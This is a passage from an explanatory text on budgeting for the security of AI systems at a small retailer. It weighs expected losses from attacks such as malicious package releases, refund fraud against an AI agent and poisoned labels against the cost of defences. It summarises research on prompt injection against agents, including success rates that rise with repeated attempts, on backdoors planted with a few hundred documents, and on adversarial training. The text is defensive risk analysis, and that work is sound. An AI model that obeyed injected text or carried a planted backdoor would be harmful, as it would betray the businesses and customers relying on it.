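Microsoft's reasoning depends partly on size, because an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide. If the retailer's agent had 2,000 conversations a day, the same event would happen about once in 500 days. But the rest of the reasoning applies equally to a small company. An attack that would close the business matters even if it is unlikely, and the estimate of its likelihood may be badly wrong.

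The retailer should therefore add a row that does not depend on anybody's incentive:

| Actor | Gain | Entry layer | Payoff layer | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including a vandal, a state or a program that escapes from a test | Not estimated | Any | The damage falls on the business and data layers | Whoever controls the gateway refunds every recent order, copies all customers' messages and deletes the order records |

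The payoff column means something slightly different in this row, since the attacker may gain nothing and only the damage is certain. Unlike the other rows, this one requires the retailer to ask what a fully informed attacker could reach and which losses the business could not recover from.

Security staff could abuse a worst-case row. Almost any weakness leads to disaster if one assumes a skilled enough attacker and enough bad luck, and a map with thirty worst cases would bring back the "TV news effect" that Intel's risk managers wanted to avoid. One or two are enough for a retailer of this size. A proposed worst case should follow a route that somebody can trace step by step through the retailer's system, and should end in a loss that the business might not survive. A chatbot that insults a customer may embarrass the retailer, but it fails the second test.

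## Choosing defences from the map

The retailer's threat map shows who could gain from an attack and how they would get in, but a budget also depends on what each attack would cost the retailer. This can be estimated as expected loss, the yearly chance of an attack times its damage. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) defines the same quantity under its accounting name, annual loss expectancy, as the cost of one incident times the yearly rate of incidents. That version suits refund fraud better because some false claims are bound to succeed, and the retailer only has to estimate how many.

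### What the attacks cost in a year

The figures below are invented, like the retailer's other figures.

| Attack | Chance or number in a year | Damage each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious gateway release | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Stolen model keys | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| False refunds | 500 | $55 | $27,500 |
| Steered purchasing | 10% | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Corrupted fraud labels | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

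The 500 false refunds are the successful claims of the fraudster with the script. Each brings the fraudster $40 but costs the retailer $55, because handling it adds $15 in staff time and fees.

Ranking the attacks by the attacker's gain would give a different order. The criminals who took over the gateway package would get about $200 worth of keys from an average victim, while the refund fraudster earns $18,500 from this retailer. The gain still matters because it helps determine the chance of an attack. The criminals attack the gateway to steal keys from 1,200 businesses, and the retailer is one of them.

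The five losses add up to $182,500. *R-BED* (2026), which describes a method for assessing AI systems, notes that expected losses can be added even when the events are connected, as long as nobody counts a loss twice. The theft of model keys through the gateway could fall under two rows here, so the retailer should count it under the gateway and keep the other row for keys stolen some other way.

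The $182,500 is an average, and no single year will match it. If the four rarer attacks are independent, none of them happens in about 76% of years, and the retailer loses only the $27,500 in refunds. In one year out of twenty it loses more than $2 million. *R-BED* therefore also calls for a stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. The retailer already has such a scenario in the worst-case row of its map. Halving the chance of a malicious gateway release would halve the expected loss from that attack, but the business would still have to survive the $2 million loss if it happened. Keeping an offline copy of the order records might do more to help it survive than reducing the chance further.

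### Spending $40,000

Suppose the retailer has $40,000 a year for defences and is considering five. One is a second source for purchases, which means that staff check each large recommendation against a quote or review that the assistant did not find. Earlier sections explain the other four.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Assumed effect | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned packages and short-lived keys | $25,000 | Cuts gateway loss by 70% and key loss by 50% | $85,000 |
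| Spending caps | $2,000 | Cuts key loss by 80% | $24,000 |
| Human approval of refunds | $8,000 | Cuts refund loss by 80% | $22,000 |
| Second source for purchases | $3,000 | Cuts purchasing loss by 60% | $9,000 |
| Label audits | $20,000 | Cuts label loss by 50% | $5,000 |

The first four defences cost $38,000 together. Their separate savings add up to $140,000, but two of them reduce the same loss. Short-lived keys cut the expected loss from stolen keys from $30,000 to $15,000. Spending caps can then remove 80% of the remaining $15,000, which saves $12,000 instead of $24,000. The total saving is therefore $128,000.

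Even this estimate assumes that caps work as well on the thefts that short-lived keys miss as on those they stop. If short-lived keys stopped only thefts that the caps would have made harmless anyway, the four defences would save $125,000. The difference is too small to affect the decision, as is often true when cheap controls overlap.

Label audits cost $20,000 a year and prevent half of the expected loss from corrupted labels. With a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, they save only $5,000 a year. They would pay for themselves only if that chance were above 4%, so the retailer should leave them out, even with twice the budget, unless new information raises its estimate above that level.

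### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody at a kettle shop knows whether the chance of a malicious gateway release is 5%. Critics of risk scores object that multiplying two guesses produces a number that looks more certain than either of them. A manager who wants a particular product can also adjust the guesses until it seems worth buying. Replacing the numbers with words does not help much. Many companies use a heat map, a coloured grid on which staff rate likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) cites evidence that such grids give arbitrary and inconsistent results.

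Huwyler proposes a common list of threats as a starting point for calculating risk. It has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler counts 53 narrower threats within these domains in one part of the paper and 52 in another, and links each domain to kinds of loss, such as lost confidentiality, legal costs or damage to reputation. An analyst turns a threat into a specific scenario, estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost, and simulates the result.

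To test the nine domains, Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from 2025 into them, and all of them fitted. This is weak support for the domains, because categories this broad leave little out. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36 and the supply chain for seven. The retailer cannot estimate the likelihood of an incident from these counts, since nobody knows how many AI systems had none. It could still use the list to check that its $2 million includes legal costs as well as repairs.

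Research papers are not a good source of probabilities either. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In a further set of surveys, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one on average. The ratio varies with the choice of reviews, and in one it was 34 to one. More usefully, Zhang points out that researchers often test attacks in favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold against many models and attackers. A retailer that used this literature to estimate its chance of being attacked would probably overestimate it.

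A better answer to the critics is to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. The table assumes the retailer already has the other defences it plans to buy.

| Defence | It pays for itself if | The retailer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of refunds | At least 182 false claims a year would succeed without it | 500 |
| Pinned packages and short-lived keys | The chance of a malicious gateway release is above 1.6% | 5% |
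| Spending caps | The chance of key theft is above 1.7% | 10% |
| Second source for purchases | The chance of steered purchasing is above 3.3% | 10% |
| Label audits | The chance of corrupted labels is above 4% | 1% |

The retailer no longer needs to justify the exact 5% figure for the gateway. If staff think the chance is between 2% and 10%, pinning is worth its cost at both ends of that range. A range of 0.5–10% would leave the decision open, and the retailer could then look for more evidence or buy a cheaper version of the defence.

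Gathering evidence also costs money. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what an experiment is worth. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that its labelling company is well run, with a 0.5% yearly risk of corruption, and a 10% chance that it is badly run, with a 5.5% risk. The average risk is 1%, as in the first table. If the retailer learned that the company was badly run, it would buy the audits and come out $7,500 ahead. There is a 10% chance of this, so knowing for certain is worth $750 a year, and an investigation that costs more is not worth paying for.

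Larger organisations feed ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value from each range thousands of times and shows the spread of results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this with experts' estimates of how often attackers try, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. It then examines how much AI would raise these figures. The calculation is close to the attacker's profit formula, with damage in place of gain.

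Such simulations can hide the cases that matter most. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) works through a poisoning scenario in which each input has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. A thousand simulations give an average yearly loss of $55,884 and a "worst" loss of $81,589 at the 95% level. But the second figure covers only results between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it leaves out the worst tenth of years. In the retailer's case, if the chance of a malicious gateway release were 6%, the loss at the 95% level would be about $2 million. At 3%, the disaster would fall just outside the cut-off and the figure would drop to $327,500, so the simulation cannot replace the worst-case row.

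The effects of the defences are guesses too, but the retailer can test some of them. Srivastava credits a control with no more than the lower end of the effect that live tests support, and with nothing if nobody has tested it under the planned conditions. To check that refund approval stops 80% of the false claims that now get through, the retailer could have staff invent similar claims and mix them in with the real ones. If reviewers caught all of the first 14, the retailer could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80%. If they missed one, they would have to catch 21 out of 22 for it to be as confident. Staff may invent easier stories than a practised fraudster would, so the test could overstate how many real false claims reviewers catch.

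### Cutting the loss without removing the incentive

Refund approval cuts the share of false claims that succeed from 5% to 1%. The retailer's loss drops from $27,500 to $5,500, but the fraudster still makes a profit of $2,500, because ten thousand claims bring in $4,000 and cost $1,000, plus $500 for the script.

The fraudster may respond by sending more claims. At 30 cents of profit per claim, the fraudster would need to send about 63,300 claims to earn the old $18,500. About 633 of them would succeed and cost the retailer about $34,800, which is more than it lost before it introduced approval. The 80% saving in the budget therefore assumes that the fraudster does not react.

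The reviewers would also have to read over six times as many false claims. Srivastava shows the effect of volume with an invented refund system in which 1% of requests are unsafe and each unsafe payment costs $200. Staff can review 600 requests a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At 300 requests a day, the company would lose $219,000 a year with no review, within its limit of $300,000. At 1,644 a day, it would lose about $828,000 even with review, because staff would see little more than a third of the requests. A trial at the lower volume would not have revealed this problem. To stay within its limit at the higher volume, the company would need 1,451 reviews a day.

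Raising the cost of each attempt reduces the profit on every claim. If a false claim cost the fraudster $0.40 instead of $0.10, for instance because each one needed a new phone number, the average claim would bring in exactly what it cost. The fraudster could not recover the $500 spent on the script by sending more claims. The requirement would also inconvenience honest customers, so the retailer might apply it only to new accounts.

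A penalty for failure can have the same effect. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analyse attack and defence as a game and find that, leaving fixed costs aside, an attack pays only if its success rate is above

(cost per attempt + penalty for failure) ÷ (reward for success + penalty for failure)

For the refund fraud without a penalty, the break-even success rate is $0.10 ÷ $40, or 0.25%. If each failed claim also cost the fraudster an account worth $1, the break-even rate would rise to about 2.7%, and the 1% success rate under approval would no longer make the fraud profitable.

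Srivastava uses a similar formula for people who could also act honestly. Someone who would gain $40 from a false claim but lose $160 if caught, perhaps because the shop would close an old account with store credit on it, should be honest once the chance of detection is above 20%. A professional with disposable accounts loses almost nothing when caught, so detection would have to be nearly certain. The retailer can therefore deter regular customers with occasional checks, but it has to make professionals pay for each attempt. Checking claims after payment may deter customers, but it does not stop false claims from being paid. Srivastava counts any money recovered later separately.

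### Attackers who move on

A fraudster who can no longer profit at the retailer can use the same script at another shop. If that shop has neither approval nor a cost per claim, the fraudster may earn almost as much there. The retailer no longer loses $27,500 a year to false refunds, but much of that loss has moved to a competitor.

This gives shops a reason to be slightly harder to cheat than their neighbours, and it makes each shop's estimates depend on what the others do. If most kettle sellers start asking for a phone number, the remaining fraudsters will concentrate on the sellers that don't. A retailer that changed nothing could then see its 500 false refunds double.

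Attackers can also switch routes within one business, as the thief in the attack tree would by turning to bribery. It helps to write the attacker's next easiest route beside each planned defence, because a control that sends a thief to an equally easy route does not prevent the loss.

Pinning package versions rarely diverts attackers to another business, because criminals who publish a malicious gateway release do not choose their victims. In the earlier example, the criminals needed 500 victims to break even, so the attack would have lost money if about 700 of the 1,200 affected businesses had pinned an older version. One retailer adds very little to that total, which is a reason for package indexes and installers to make pinning the default instead of leaving it to each business.

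### Whether the model itself should resist attacks

The retailer's budget covers only defences around its models. The retailer could instead try to make the models harder to fool, as much of the research on attacks recommended for some years. The usual method, adversarial training, is to train the model on examples altered to fool it, so that it learns to classify them correctly.

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Samsinger and colleagues use published results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that the adversarially trained model gives more correct answers overall only if attackers have altered more than about 17% of the pictures. With another group's method, the threshold was about 10%. They write that attackers might realistically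 control as little as 1%, so a rational defender might keep the ordinary model even under constant attack.

Their calculation treats a mistake on an altered picture as no worse than any other mistake. That assumption is doubtful for the retailer's fraud detector, since accepting a fraudulent order can cost far more than refusing an honest one. If a missed attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 17% threshold would fall to about 2%.

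*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) extends this to companies in general and argues that most don't need attack-resistant models. It defines risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and a resistant model has to reduce that risk by more than it loses through ordinary errors. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a resistant one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, assuming all errors cost the same. The picture classifier lost almost eight points, far more than that allows. Training a resistant model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

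They then rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical, because anyone who knows that much usually has an easier way in. They call poisoning unrealistic for the average company, and think existing privacy techniques can deal with attempts to extract information from a model. They rate only evasion, altering an input so that the model misjudges it, as "realistic". Even against evasion, they recommend other measures first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining every few months so that a prepared attack is out of date, or checking a random sample of decisions by hand.

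Raff and colleagues support this with eight cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key, rather than trying to build a better face recogniser. In another, researchers got past the antivirus product Cylance by adding harmless-looking text to malicious files. In that case, a model that resisted such changes was one of the few real remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

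The exceptions follow from attackers' incentives. Governments face states that can afford several kinds of attack at once, banks offer a large reward, and a company that supplies models to others can expose all its customers. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies close the ordinary ways in, fooling the model will eventually become the attacker's cheapest route, so they recommend planning for models that resist such attacks in the long term.

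The ratings come from the researchers' own judgement, and later events have weakened some of them. They doubted that attackers would steal a model's abilities when they could build their own model, but the distillation campaigns alleged by US agencies suggest that some do. They also rated poisoning as unrealistic, partly because it would take a lot of data, but later experiments planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

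Agents are a more serious problem for the argument. Raff and colleagues first circulated it in 2023, when most companies' models sorted transactions or pictures, and they left out cases in which people worked entirely by hand. Prompt injection is often done by hand, and an agent that reads email and web pages takes in text by strangers all day. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's security response team, which considers indirect injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals and can try again.

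*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic figures on how much repeated attempts help an attacker. In tests on programming agents, injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks reliably. A developer who measured only single attempts would still have badly underestimated the risk.

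However, the retailer no longer faces quite the choice that Raff and colleagues analysed. It rents its language models, so it does not pay for adversarial training, and a more resistant model need not be less capable. In Google's tests with agent swarms, the more capable Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash. The retailer can buy some resistance by paying for a better model, and the price difference belongs in its defence budget.

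Even the better model failed in a third of the scenarios. If the weakness is permanent, as the title of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests, the retailer has to limit what a deceived agent can do. Microsoft's advice, cited above, is to isolate text from strangers and use fixed rules to block data from leaving the system. Both are the kind of measure outside the model that Raff and colleagues recommend. Their advice on where to spend money therefore holds up better for agents than their claim that most organisations face little risk.

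### Why organisations spend too little

Many companies never compare defences. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site, about attacks on machine learning. Nearly half had not heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

The interviews suggest that ignorance was only part of the reason. Nobody had assigned the job of protecting models, so data scientists assumed the security staff would do it, although the two groups rarely spoke. One said, "It's not my problem, actually." Projects ran on tight schedules, and specialists were expensive. Some interviewees would not accept a defence that made a model less accurate, particularly in finance, where errors cost money directly. Most also had no way to notice an attack, because they monitored their models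 for errors but not for attackers.

The study is dated, and its 21 freelancers cannot represent an industry. Newer research suggests partial progress. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle AI risks in general, including ethical ones. Awareness has grown and more companies use toolkits and guidelines, but training is still limited and support uneven.

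Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. Their survey had only 12 participants, some recruited at a 2023 conference, so the evidence is not strong and is less recent than the paper's date suggests. The finding does fit what Mink and colleagues heard from people who built models.

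Even security staff adopt AI before they trust it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres. They widely recommended safeguards such as running models on their own computers, but few had put any of these safeguards in place. Many wanted to use the models anyway because they felt that competitors would. A company in that position sees the cost of waiting every quarter, but it may go years without a loss from an attack, because the expected loss is only an average.

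### Losses that fall on others

A company can rationally spend too little on security when others bear some of the harm from a breach. In the economic model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm that deploys AI spends nothing on security if its own loss from a breach would be small enough. Harm to its customers affects that decision only if it leads to legal claims or lost business.

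Suppose a malicious gateway release would also cost the retailer's customers $1 million, through fraud and exposed messages. If pinning has reduced the chance of such a release from 5% to 1.5% a year, the customers' expected loss is $15,000 a year. Deleting old messages might halve this at a cost of $6,000. The customers would be $7,500 better off, but the retailer would be $6,000 worse off and so would have no financial reason to delete them. If a court would make the retailer compensate its customers in full, deleting the messages would save it $1,500 after costs.

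Companies that build agents may face the same temptation. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers often leave security to the model, with vague instructions, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. A shop that buys such an agent bears the losses from an attack but lacks the knowledge to prevent them.

Laws can move some of these losses back to whoever could prevent them. A business may have to honour what its chatbot promises, and Mercor's contractors are suing it over the stolen data. In the economic model above, legal liability raises a firm's loss from a breach, which can push the firm past the threshold where it starts to spend on defence. Very high liability can also lead a firm to give up AI altogether, which makes sense only if the harm to others outweighs the benefit.

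The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a documented process for managing risks, whether or not an attack has happened. Huwyler (2025) treated this as an imminent reason to start calculating expected losses. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

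The postponement matters to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, because such software is on the Act's high-risk list. The company can put off the cost, but in the meantime applicants and employers bear more of the risk from hidden text in CVs. A careful company would probably start anyway, since building such a process takes time and a system sold today may still be in use in 2028. The retailer is less affected because refunds and purchasing are not on the list, which covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

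Customers can sometimes achieve the same through contracts. One engineer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken security courses to convince big clients that the firm took data privacy seriously. The retailer is too small to make such demands of a model company, but it could make them of the company that labels its transactions. A large customer could also make them of the retailer.
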